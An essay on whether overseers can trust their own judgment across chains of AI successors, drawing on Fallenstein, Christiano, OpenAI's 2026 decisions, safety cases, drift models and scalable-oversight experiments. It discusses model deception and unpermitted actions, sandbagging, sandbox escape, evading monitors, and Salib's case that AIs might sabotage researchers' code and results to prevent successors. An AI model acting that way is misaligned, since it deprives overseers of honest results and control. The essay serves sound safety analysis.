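The driver's hundred successes prove little because a broken gauge would have produced the same score. If the needle were stuck at "full", she would have believed each time that the tank was full and counted another success. The perfect score was certain either way, so if she was 70% confident in the gauge at the start, she should still be 70% confident at the end.

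Now suppose she lowers a dipstick into the tank on three occasions when the fuel level might be anything. A working gauge would agree with the dipstick 95% of the time, allowing for small errors, and a stuck one 20% of the time, by luck. If the two agree on all three occasions, her confidence should rise from 70% to more than 99%. That is a much larger increase than a hundred checks that the gauge couldn't have failed would justify.

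In *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), Michael Titelbaum answers the bootstrapping problem by objecting to "no-lose" investigations, which might support a hypothesis but could never count against it. His objection doesn't apply to most everyday self-trust. A woman who remembers leaving her keys in a drawer can test her memory by looking, and she may find the drawer empty. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain can check how often it rains after such forecasts, and may turn out to be wrong. Both tests rely on the senses, so Alston's circularity remains for the senses themselves, but neither test uses the faculty being tested to judge the result.

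Richard Foley's answer, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), accepts that nobody can have a guarantee that their faculties are reliable. All inquiry requires some self-trust that argument can't fully support, and Foley thinks people should make up for this by being willing to criticise themselves. He argues that trusting oneself commits one to trusting others, at least until there is a reason not to, because other people's faculties are broadly similar to one's own and one's opinions owe a great deal to theirs. He extends this default trust to one's own future opinions.

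Foley's argument gives today's reviewers a default reason to trust next year's reviewers, whose minds will work much like theirs. The argument is weaker where next year's verdict comes largely from a new model, because the model may err in ways that no person does. People also lose this default reason when they have grounds to think that something will distort their later opinions, and van Fraassen's reflection principle fails in the same cases.

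A laboratory can usefully distinguish the parts of its record that its own judgment scored from the parts that something else scored. A reviewer who rereads last year's transcripts and agrees with all her verdicts has learned that she is consistent. That has some value, but if she can't recognise a certain kind of dishonesty, she will have missed it both times. Colleagues can provide a more independent check by hiding faults in the transcripts and counting how many she finds. Events outside the laboratory, such as a customer discovering that a model deleted his files, can also provide such a check, and they can reveal faults that nobody had thought of.

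So Christiano is right that observation can support people's trust in their own judgment, if the observations could have shown that judgment to be wrong. This condition is easy to meet when people predict whether a model will finish a task, because they can see whether it does. It is hardest to meet when a reviewer concludes that a model has no hidden fault, because a reviewer who is wrong may never find out.

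### What a good record leaves out

Fallenstein's main reply to views like Christiano's concerns situations that haven't happened yet, which a record can't cover. In the MIRI interview, she considers whether a change that an AI makes to itself early on will still work as planned once the AI is far more intelligent than people and operates well beyond Earth. Nobody can test this without already having such an AI's resources. She concludes that people need to reason abstractly about situations completely unlike any they can simulate, and to be extremely confident in the result.

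She also questions whether people have the relevant record, because the basic design of their brains stays the same even when they give up deep commitments. People switch between being committed environmentalists and thinking environmentalism is fundamentally misguided, but nobody becomes a "triangularist" who feels a moral duty to make all everyday tools triangular. Human stability is therefore evidence about minds that share one design.

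Fallenstein's thought experiment removes that limit by imagining Steinhardt himself running as a computer program and rewriting his own mind. He wants to become superintelligent while keeping his values, so that he can save the world, and considers a very long series of mostly small changes. Fallenstein expected him to lose his values, stop working altogether, or give up most of the changes for lack of confidence. She said a convincing case that he could succeed would move her towards thinking the Löbian obstacle is unimportant in practice.

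The experiment shows how bootstrapping could affect even a very careful reasoner. After a thousand changes, the emulated Steinhardt might look through his notes and find that every change had gone well. But those changes would have shaped the mind he used to judge them. If one made him slightly more tolerant of cruelty, he would judge the later ones with that tolerance. His record would look good to him whether or not he had kept his original values.

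Steinhardt could protect himself by keeping an unmodified copy and occasionally asking it what it thought of him. Christiano relies on a similar check in his essay, pointing out that earlier versions of a system can watch their successors operate. He argues that if a change brings only a small improvement, the old version can oversee the new one from start to finish, listening to its arguments and judging its finished work. The unmodified Steinhardt could do this for a while, but as the modified one got further ahead, the original would have to rely more on explanations from the mind he was supposed to be judging.

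Christiano also thinks ordinary testing can achieve fairly high confidence, because the errors that matter most are much easier to avoid than errors in general. Such an error must leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its aim, and must also lead the program to conceal the change. He adds that an unforeseen situation is unlikely to defeat several different supervisory systems at once. He and Fallenstein also disagree about how many changes a chain would contain.

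His first point is strongest for programs that engineers edit by hand, where an error with such particular effects would be quite a coincidence. It is weaker for a language model, because training rewards whatever scores well, and a model that looks better than it is will often score well. His point about several supervisors holds up better, provided the supervisors really differ. Three monitors that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent, but they could miss the full 10% if they shared a blind spot.

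Fallenstein's own remedy is formal proof, with a computer checking each step. Because a cosmic ray can always hit a transistor, a proof can only establish what a program would do on an ideal computer, and she would use probabilities for the real one. Luke Muehlhauser, her interviewer, objected that formal verification takes a great deal of human labour and scales poorly. She expected future AIs to be able to do this work. Overseers who wanted proofs would then depend on AIs to write them. They could check the steps with a small, fixed program, but they would still have to judge whether the theorem matched what they meant by "safe".

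At this point in the argument, the two sides nearly agree about strong relocation. Fallenstein, one of the researchers who took the Löbian obstacle most seriously, conceded that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into it. She meant "ordinary" to exclude only people who write out formal proofs in a fixed system and have a computer check them. A release committee that argues over test results isn't doing that, so her concession implies that strong relocation is false of such a committee.

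A conditional version of strong relocation survives this reply. If overseers needed confidence that only proof can provide, they would have to adopt a proof system, and they would face Löb's theorem when that system had to approve its own replacement. But Fallenstein's reason for requiring proof was that she knew no other way to become so confident, and she accepted learning from experience where people can recover from a mistake. Whether strong relocation ever applies to human overseers therefore depends on how often their mistakes would be irreversible, which logic can't settle. Her doubts about ordinary confidence support weak relocation, because they are doubts about whether human trust in later judgment is well founded.

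### The decision against GPT-6.1 Astra

AI companies already approve and stop models in the way Christiano describes, on evidence and judgment. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users honestly which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

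Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and keeping it from being lazy when it meets difficulties. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but the tests alone could not determine how much honesty and restraint OpenAI would give up for a more persistent model, so someone had to decide. Jain said the model "didn't quite" meet OpenAI's bar for safety and alignment.

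The predecessor's record would have been a poor guide here. When OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a new suite of alignment tests and a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool. Within weeks, the company found that the next version was worse at staying within scope. Staff who extended the earlier trend would have expected further improvement. The company avoided that mistake by testing again and giving the new results more weight than the old ones.

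The decision also shows that OpenAI's tests are not like the stuck gauge, because a model that the company wanted to release failed them. This is some evidence that the tests work, but only for faults of the kind they detected. Nobody can fully check the result, because users never had the chance to discover whether the model was worse than the tests suggested, or fine. A laboratory gets feedback from users only on the models it approves, so it may learn that it has been too lenient but will rarely learn that it has been too strict.

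An incident earlier in the summer is a better example of outside correction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole course of action, then restored limited access. Real use provided the outside check, and the overseers changed their methods because of what it showed.

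Fallenstein could cite the same incident, since the model failed in a situation that nobody had tested. The overseers could recover because they had given the model limited access, noticed the failures and could still withdraw it. Her argument is about changes after which nobody could do any of this.

A laboratory can narrow the gap between what it has tried and what it plans to do by working up in stages. In August, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" through smaller-scale training and evaluations. Mistakes in smaller runs do less harm, but these runs are good evidence about the large run only if a fault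 that matters there would already be visible at the smaller scale.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after dropping the previous version. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and had recently resumed it with the models cut off from the internet. This restriction makes sense if the staff did not yet trust the models enough, because it limits the harm a mistaken approval can do.

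### Writing the grounds down

On the day its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra became public, OpenAI proposed a more demanding form of approval. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. The idea of applying them to AI is a few years old, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented them as one way for developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

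Each step in a safety case has the form "this evidence makes that claim likely", and new evidence can undermine any step, so a safety case is not a proof in the sense of Löb's theorem. It is closer to a written version of Christiano's empirical trust, with the advantage that outsiders can see what each claim is based on.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the measures OpenAI suggested. One could arrange some of them into a small safety case for letting a training run continue.

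| Claim | Evidence for it | What could make the evidence misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can't escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where it trains | Intermediate versions of frontier models attack the sandbox, and engineers close the gaps they find | The attacking models may not try their hardest |
| Live monitoring will catch dangerous actions in time | The monitor detects most misaligned actions in trials and can pause the run automatically | Real misaligned actions may not look like the ones in the trials |
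| The model's written reasoning shows what it intends | Automated graders can't see the reasoning, so training doesn't directly reward hiding things there | The model may learn to leave its intentions out for other reasons |
| The tests reflect how the model normally behaves | Developers track whether it recognises tests, and stop if it does so too often | It may recognise tests without showing it |

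Epistemic circularity would show up in the right-hand column. If the evidence that a monitor works consists of incidents that the same monitor found, a critic can point to the line and ask for another source. Staff who kept the argument in their heads might never notice the circularity. The column also shows how much the evidence depends on AI, since models carry out the attacks. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Transformer reported that OpenAI had admitted it probably couldn't catch the model if it deliberately and covertly underperformed. So a sandbox that has withstood a model's attacks is reassuring only to the extent that the model was really trying to escape.

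OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. This is close to Fallenstein's complaint about records. An aircraft that has flown a thousand times is much the same machine on its next flight, so its history is good evidence about that flight, but a new model may differ from the last one in exactly the ways a safety case has to cover.

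The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use of the finished model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. At each stage, the company judges whether the protections are sufficient together. An internal advisory group may review the company's conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

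These layers of review make mistakes less likely if the reviewers have their own evidence. If the board committee reads only a summary from the staff whose decision it is overseeing, its verdict adds little to theirs, and the organisation faces the same bootstrapping problem.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) described in December a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, that extended the idea to the whole industry. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of ability. Common safety standards would also limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. OpenAI holds that society should decide how far AI may go. Society would need a record of how well the safety techniques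 work, so it matters who keeps that record.

OpenAI prefers to start measuring a model's ability with perplexity, which indicates how well the model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. A regulator that relied on them would be trusting the developer's own measurements.

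The proposal is stronger on what companies should have to show at the first limit. OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Such a rule would protect the evidence that later approvals depend on. Even a laboratory with a long, honest record of good decisions would have to stop at that limit if its staff could no longer tell whether the next decision was good.

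## How errors accumulate or get corrected over many successors

Fallenstein wanted near-certainty before each change that an AI makes to itself, while Christiano was content with a good estimate. Part of this disagreement depends on the number of checks, because a 1% risk per check may be acceptable over ten checks but intolerable over a thousand. It also matters whether a later overseer can correct an earlier one's mistakes.

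### When every mistake is final

Suppose a chain has n checks, and each lets through a disastrous successor with probability p. The failures are independent, and nobody can undo one. The chance that every check succeeds is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each check carries an independent probability p of approving a successor with a disastrous fault, the chance of completing n checks without such a mistake is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, that chance is about 90% for ten checks and 37% for a hundred. Even a careful overseer can run a 1% risk per check. If 5% of candidate models have a disastrous fault and the overseer misses one in five of those faults, then p = 5% × 20% = 1%.

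The formula also gives the risk that an overseer can accept at each check.

| Number of checks | Acceptable risk per check for a 90% chance of overall success | Acceptable risk per check for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about 1 in 95 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | about 1 in 950 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 9.5 billion | about 1 in 100 billion |

In her interview with MIRI, Fallenstein imagines an AI that has to keep the same goals through billions of rewrites. She says that a risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite would give a 99% chance of success.

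No record of past checks could establish a figure like that. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successes in a row, and showing that it is below 1 in 100 billion takes about 300 billion. A laboratory that counts only its releases could not establish even the figure in the ten-check row, because it will never make 3,000 releases. It would have to count something more numerous, such as planted faults that its reviewers found, and then argue that real faults are about as easy to find.

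### Billions of rewrites or tens of changes

In the essay on Arbital, Christiano says that talk of billions of changes is misleading and that even in the most extreme case one should perhaps speak of "tens". Ten improvements of 30% each multiply to 1.3¹⁰, or more than 13, and he considers 30% a fairly small gain for a significant change to software. A system 13 times as good at designing AI would make the earlier design work obsolete. He doesn't think bugs are catastrophic before AI does most of the design, so the dangerous period contains few changes.

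Christiano argues that even if improvements arrive steadily, a developer loses little speed by saving them up and putting them into use together. Just before a 30% package goes into use, the developer is working at 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the speed it could have had. The loss is thus at most about 23%, and it is smaller for most of the wait.

He also rejects the idea that a change made of many small edits must be very likely to fail. Ten changes with a 1% risk each leave about a 90% chance of success. Splitting each change into a hundred edits, each with a hundredth of the risk, leaves the chance about the same. So the number of steps matters only if the risk per step doesn't shrink with the size of the step. Fallenstein's billions of rewrites are alarming if each one, however minor, has its own small chance of corrupting the AI's goals.

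The two counts also cover different periods, since Fallenstein follows the AI far into superintelligence, while Christiano stops when AI has overtaken the work of its present designers. After that, AIs continue to judge their successors, so Christiano's count limits how many changes people have to vet but not the total risk. The later AIs may well be better at vetting than people are, but that helps only if the first few tens of changes went well enough for those AIs to want to vet their successors properly.

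### Failures that come together

Christiano points out that the failures of related changes are highly correlated, so multiplying their individual chances of success is too pessimistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an overseer's methods have a blind spot that makes each check fail 10% of the time, and that no check fails otherwise. Any single check has a 1% chance of failing, but the chance of getting through a hundred checks without a failure is about 90%, rather than the 37% it would be if failures were independent, because the failures are concentrated in the cases where the blind spot exists.

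Shared blind spots are bad among supervisors of the same model, but it is somewhat reassuring if a single overseer's errors at different times have a common cause.

In this example, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from a single possibility, that the method has a blind spot. If the overseer can see failures, twenty checks without one lower the chance that the blind spot exists from 10% to a little over 1%, but if failures would stay hidden, the chance remains 10%.

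Steinhardt suggested using correlation deliberately. MIRI's interviewer quotes him as saying that he would first try a martingale, a tool from probability theory that can limit the total chance of failure over extremely long periods even when every step involves some randomness. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. One example is the money held by a gambler who makes only fair bets. Suppose she starts with $1, can't borrow, and stops if she reaches $100. However long she plays, she will have no more than $1 on average, so her chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%.

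One could give a chain of successors a danger score that starts at 1, can't fall below 0, and means disaster at 100. If no change raises the expected score, the chance of disaster is at most 1%, however many changes there are. If the first change carries a 0.5% chance of immediate disaster, the score has to fall to about 0.5 when disaster doesn't happen, which leaves a risk of about 0.5% for all later changes combined. A chain that took a 1% risk at its first change could take no risk after that.

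Fallenstein regarded this as a more flexible version of her own answer. It allows slightly larger risks under certain circumstances, but she thought most rewrites would still have to be extremely safe. The budget supports her view, since 1% spread over a billion changes leaves almost no risk for a typical one. However, the score can also fall when somebody finds and fixes an old fault, which makes room for new risks. Somebody also has to estimate the score. If the overseer does it, and the overseer may itself be going wrong, the estimate can fall while the danger grows.

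### Drift that an overseer can repair

An invented model shows how much difference repair makes. Let e be the overseer's drift, meaning how far its standards have moved from the ones it started with, on an arbitrary scale. Each generation changes e by

d − r·e·(1 − e/E)

Here d is the drift that each generation adds, and the rest of the equation describes repair. An overseer with sound judgment would remove a fraction r of the existing drift e. A drifted overseer removes a smaller fraction because it has partly accepted the standards it ought to correct. The factor 1 − e/E represents its remaining judgment, which falls to zero at e = E. Beyond that point, its corrections add to the drift.

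If d = 1, r = 0.25 and E = 20, repair exactly balances new drift when 0.25e(1 − e/20) = 1. This simplifies to e² − 20e + 80 = 0, so e = 10 ± √20, or about 5.5 and 14.5. The error in a chain that starts below 14.5 settles near 5.5, but above 14.5 it keeps growing because each generation adds more drift than the overseer can remove.

Repair is greatest halfway to E, where it equals rE/4, or 1.25 with these numbers. If each generation adds 1.5, repair can never keep up, whatever the starting point.

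| New drift per generation | Starting drift | Drift after 10 generations | What happens later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 4.4 | Settles near 5.5 |
| 1 | 14 | 13.2 | Settles near 5.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 16.2 | Passes 20 in generation 19 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 7.3 | Passes 20 in generation 42 |

The chains that start at 14 and 15 are hard to tell apart at first, with drifts of 13.95 and 15.06 after one generation. The chain in the bottom row is even more misleading. Its drift grows by 1.5 in the first generation and by only about 0.25 in the twentieth, so a plot of those twenty generations would show the curve flattening just before it begins to steepen.

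The model also complicates Christiano's point about saving up improvements. If an overseer combines two generations into one package, it may face twice the drift with only one opportunity for repair. With the numbers above, d becomes 2, which makes a safe chain unsafe. The overseer could avoid this by deliberately using the longer interval for more repair work.

Nobody has measured d, r or E for a real laboratory, and a single number can't describe everything that may change in an overseer. Real drift would come in irregular jumps. A chain that had settled at 5.5 could recover from most of them, but not from a single jump of more than 9. Still, the model makes weak relocation more precise. If it is roughly right, an overseer can be imperfect and can change somewhat, but it has to notice and undo its own drift faster than new models add to it.

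### Basins that pull a chain back

Christiano has proposed that something similar holds for corrigible AIs, which accept correction from people and help with it. A sufficiently corrigible AI would help people find and fix the ways it wasn't yet corrigible, so small defects would shrink from one version to the next. He calls the set of starting points from which this happens a basin, like a valley where water runs down to the lowest point. In the invented model with d = 1, the basin is every drift below 14.5.

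*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, extends the idea to AIs that people defer to almost completely. These AIs would do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle risks from outside, and make the strategic decisions. Being corrigible isn't enough for that, because an AI could be entirely willing to accept correction and still make a catastrophic mistake by misjudging a confusing situation. AIs are in the essay's "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make later AIs more so.

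The first AIs would not have to be perfect, and people could make up for some of their weaknesses. For example, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation was good enough at them. The essay recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, partly because people can oversee weaker AIs more easily.

The Redwood Research essay says it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to get into, and whether it exists at all, though its author is fairly confident that something like it does. The author thinks a more plausible worry is that the basin exists but is very hard to reach. The essay mostly sets aside the possibility that the first AIs are scheming against people, but acknowledges that avoiding this is a large part of the difficulty. A scheming AI would add drift on purpose and try to hide it.

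Staying in the basin also takes work. According to the essay, the research needed to keep AIs of a given ability in the basin might be negligible compared with the research needed to reach that ability, or it might be ten times as much. In the invented model, this work keeps r high. With d = 1 and E = 20, the basin exists only if r is above 0.2, so a laboratory that started at r = 0.25 would lose its basin if it cut repair by more than a fifth.

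A laboratory in a race might make that cut because delay carries risks from rivals and other dangers. The author tentatively estimates that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. The author also warns that the AIs themselves may not know how much effort to put into staying in the basin, because it is hard to measure how well they are doing.

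People may also keep the formal power to correct AIs but lose the ability to use it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a scenario in which a group of superintelligences called Safer-4 must obey a human Oversight Committee. Safer-4 negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objection. Whenever its members objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they eventually agreed.

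The members may have been wrong every time. But a persuasive AI with bad goals would have produced the same record, so their agreement is weak evidence that the AI's goals are good. Either way, the members no longer correct errors. If errors don't accumulate over the chain of successors, it will be because Safer-4 corrects itself.

### Whether trust can pass down the chain

AI safety researcher Josh Clymer's 2025 proposal for handing safety research to AI relies on the AIs finding and fixing small problems with their alignment. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small nudge but leaves the bowl after a hard enough one. He admits he doesn't know whether real AIs behave like this.

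In the discussion that followed, Clymer illustrated his plan with the chain of simulated Yudkowskys, each able to do twice as many months' work as the one before, and distinguished trust from control. The three-month version can control the six-month version during short tasks by leaving it no way to do harm, but then has to trust it to create the twelve-month version. Control therefore doesn't carry down the chain, and the last versions would be fully capable of doing something other than what people want. Clymer claims that trust does carry down. He calls an AI trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour in use in every way that matters for safety.

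Clymer argues by induction that if the first AIs look after their own safety as well as human overseers would, and this remains true from each moment to the next, it will remain true throughout. This argument is about relative safety, so a chain of successors could still drift just as badly without people in it as with them. Clymer grants that safe behaviour might break down quickly in both cases.

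The induction also requires the AIs to go wrong in different circumstances. If they were all copies of one model, a single persuasive philosophical argument could spread through the whole population and change its values, whereas a human overseer might have noticed it spreading.

Yudkowsky asked how such a process could start. If people can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, how can they train an AI to report good ones honestly? He gave the example of the Open Philanthropy Foundation, a large funder of AI safety work, wanting an AI in 2020 that would say so if the foundation's expectation of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. The foundation could train the AI only on its own material, and its judges kept giving prizes to essays arguing that AI was even less risky than the foundation thought. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to reassure the judges.

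Yudkowsky accepted that training can turn the ability to recognise a solution into the ability to produce one, but said that where people can't recognise a solution, training finds and exploits the flaws in their judgment. He said this applied to MIRI as much as to Open Philanthropy. His objection concerns the first link in the chain. In the invented model, it is the claim that people would start the chain outside the basin.

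Clymer agreed that training AIs to say what people want to hear would fail. He would train them to imitate how people improve their opinions over a long period, and would look closely at how they respond to new evidence. An AI that changed its mind as reasonably as the most reasonable people do could then work for the equivalent of many years and reach conclusions that its trainers had not reached.

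Yudkowsky's own example offers Clymer some support. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, on which the foundation based its view, gave about a 5% chance that AI able to transform the world would be affordable to train by 2028. According to other participants in the discussion, she later gave about a 25% chance of a substantially weaker milestone by that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but someone inside the institution did move towards earlier dates, and an AI that had learned how she reasons might have done the same. However, she could watch AI progress from year to year, while an AI judging whether its successor is secretly misaligned may get no such evidence until it is too late.

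Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could safely train a machine "actress" to play him. He thought a mind capable of the part would be past the threshold at which it starts to reflect on itself and make itself more coherent, and would become dangerous. Clymer said he wouldn't be surprised if this happened by default. He thought preventing it in the early versions was most of the problem people have to solve, and hoped those versions would prevent it in their successors. This is a significant concession, because people must establish trust in the early versions by other means before it can extend to later ones.

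Another participant asked what Clymer would do if he detected an early version planning to behave well until it was time to create its successor. Training the AI not to have such thoughts would probably teach it to hide them. Clymer suggested training against one detection tool and using a different one to check whether the problem was gone. The participant replied that researchers would mostly be unable to tell whether they had made progress or had only trained away the signal. Clymer agreed that the work is tricky and requires paranoia. This is a weakness in any hope for a self-correcting basin, because an overseer that trains away its evidence of drift will believe it is repairing itself.

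Some objections did not involve deception. One commenter compared the AIs to a musician who is kind to everyone, takes charge of the economy and ruins it. His kindness was real, but it didn't give him the skills the new job demanded. Clymer replied that developers would test the AIs' skills separately, and that AIs that follow instructions would not need to settle new moral questions when the stakes were high. The commenter doubted this, because the plan has AIs make almost all the decisions about their successors.

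Another commenter argued that ten copies with three months each could not do what one person does in six, because some thinking has to happen in sequence, and said that a roughly similar experiment had failed. Clymer conceded that the chain of simulations was probably far from the best method and said he had used it mainly as an illustration. He expected developers to train AIs mostly on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, with some later training on tasks that are hard to judge. That plan is more realistic, but it raises Yudkowsky's question again, because deciding whether a successor is safe is one of the tasks that are hard to judge.

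### An AI that would rather not have a successor

An AI that saw these difficulties might decline to build a successor. Salib thinks this is likely, because the AI would have as much trouble passing on its goals as people do.

An AI could easily copy its programmed objective, but training often produces goals that only resemble that objective. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys it had collected. During training, there were always more chests than keys. When researchers moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, although half were useless.

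Suppose an AI rewarded for making paper clips has come to care about bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to care about casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would see it as a dangerous failure. To pass on the goal of bending metal, the first AI would have to find that goal among the billions of numbers that make up its mind, and nobody yet knows how to do this.

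Salib argues that whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to do so, to recognise the danger, and to align the improved version. He expects AI to recognise the danger first, because most people can understand that danger, and to solve alignment last, because nobody has solved it yet. A rational AI of about human ability would then pause until it knew how to align its successors. In May 2024, he predicted that progress would level off for a time at that point if the decision were left to AIs.

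Claude's growing share of the work at Anthropic doesn't look like such a pause. But Claude works under people's instructions, while Salib's argument is about AIs with their own goals to protect.

Even if Salib is right, the pause protects people only while it lasts. An AI that solves alignment for itself learns how to make its successors want what it wants. If it wants something harmful to people, every later generation will want the same. Because their goals don't drift from the AI's, they never get any closer to human goals. Salib recognises this, and rates the danger to people as high when an AI can align its successors before it sees the risk, because it would then improve itself as far as possible without pausing.

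Salib argues in a shorter version for an online forum that these cases are unlikely to end badly. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it very soon, since they can already improve AI. In the case he considers most likely, the AI is stuck at roughly human ability, so people have a real chance of solving alignment first. This is a reason for hope but not a guarantee, because the AI might work faster than people, and Salib acknowledges that people could waste their advantage by pushing AI past human level anyway.

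Readers of the forum version doubted that an AI would pause, because it could improve in ways that seem safe, such as running on faster processors, adding a search engine, or making temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought them less likely to transform what the AI can do. Another reader suggested that the AI could change itself gradually and return to a backup if its goals began to shift. Salib answered that an AI whose goals had already shifted would want to keep the new ones, like the overseer in the invented model that has drifted too far to repair itself.

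Salib also considers what AIs might do if people insisted on building more capable models against the AIs' wishes. They could add bugs to the researchers' code, corrupt their data, or produce false results to misdirect their work. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from destroying themselves. For a laboratory that relies on its present model to help test the next one, such sabotage would also make the test results false, and the staff would have no reason to think the model would falsify only results about a successor it feared.

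## How well people judge stronger systems with AI help

A release committee often can't find out whether its verdict was right, so researchers test assisted oversight on questions with known answers, such as which player in a game is lying or whether a scientific claim is true. They measure how often a weaker judge answers correctly. Studies of people at work are harder to interpret, but they show what happens when AI produces more than anyone has time to read.

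### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent that is usually more capable. For each game, they gave every model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the opponent's rating is g points higher, the overseer wins with probability

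1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

An overseer level with its opponent wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. To measure general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate of oversight if the final opponent were 400 points of general ability ahead of the first overseer. The estimates assume the best number of intermediate steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one.

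| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one hidden enemy among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side in an argument between two models | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must notice a hidden fault that another model put in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
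| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly at all | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never succeeds, so even a 10% success rate reflects some skill. Debate's much higher rate therefore doesn't show that it is the best method.

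The results for single checks are more encouraging. In three of the four games, extra ability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents. In the fourth, the coding game, it helped opponents more, but only because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Inspectors were no more likely to miss a working fault when a stronger model had made it.

In a chain, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next, and the chain fails if any step fails. Suppose the final model is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the game gives overseers a 200-point advantage over opponents of equal ability. With a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind in the game and wins 15% of the time. With two steps of 250 points, each overseer is only 50 points behind and wins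 43% of the time, so both win 18% of the time. With three steps, each overseer is slightly ahead and wins 55% of the time, but all three win only 16% of the time.

Engels and colleagues find that dividing a large jump in ability into small steps and checking each one helps far more where overseers have a large advantage over opponents of equal ability, in some cases raising the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. Where the opponents have the advantage, a single step is best. Smaller steps are therefore not always safer.

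All the players were language models, and the researchers had instructed the opponents to misbehave. People might have done better in the coding game, since many of the planted faults would have been obvious to them. The estimates for chains also assume that the steps are independent, but in a laboratory a fault that one overseer misses may weaken the next overseer.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

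A laboratory can ask a second model to check the first, but this adds little if both models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It builds on an older formula that counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, and allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

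similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would be expected to be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they exceed that level by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The newer measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for the probability that each model gave to every option.

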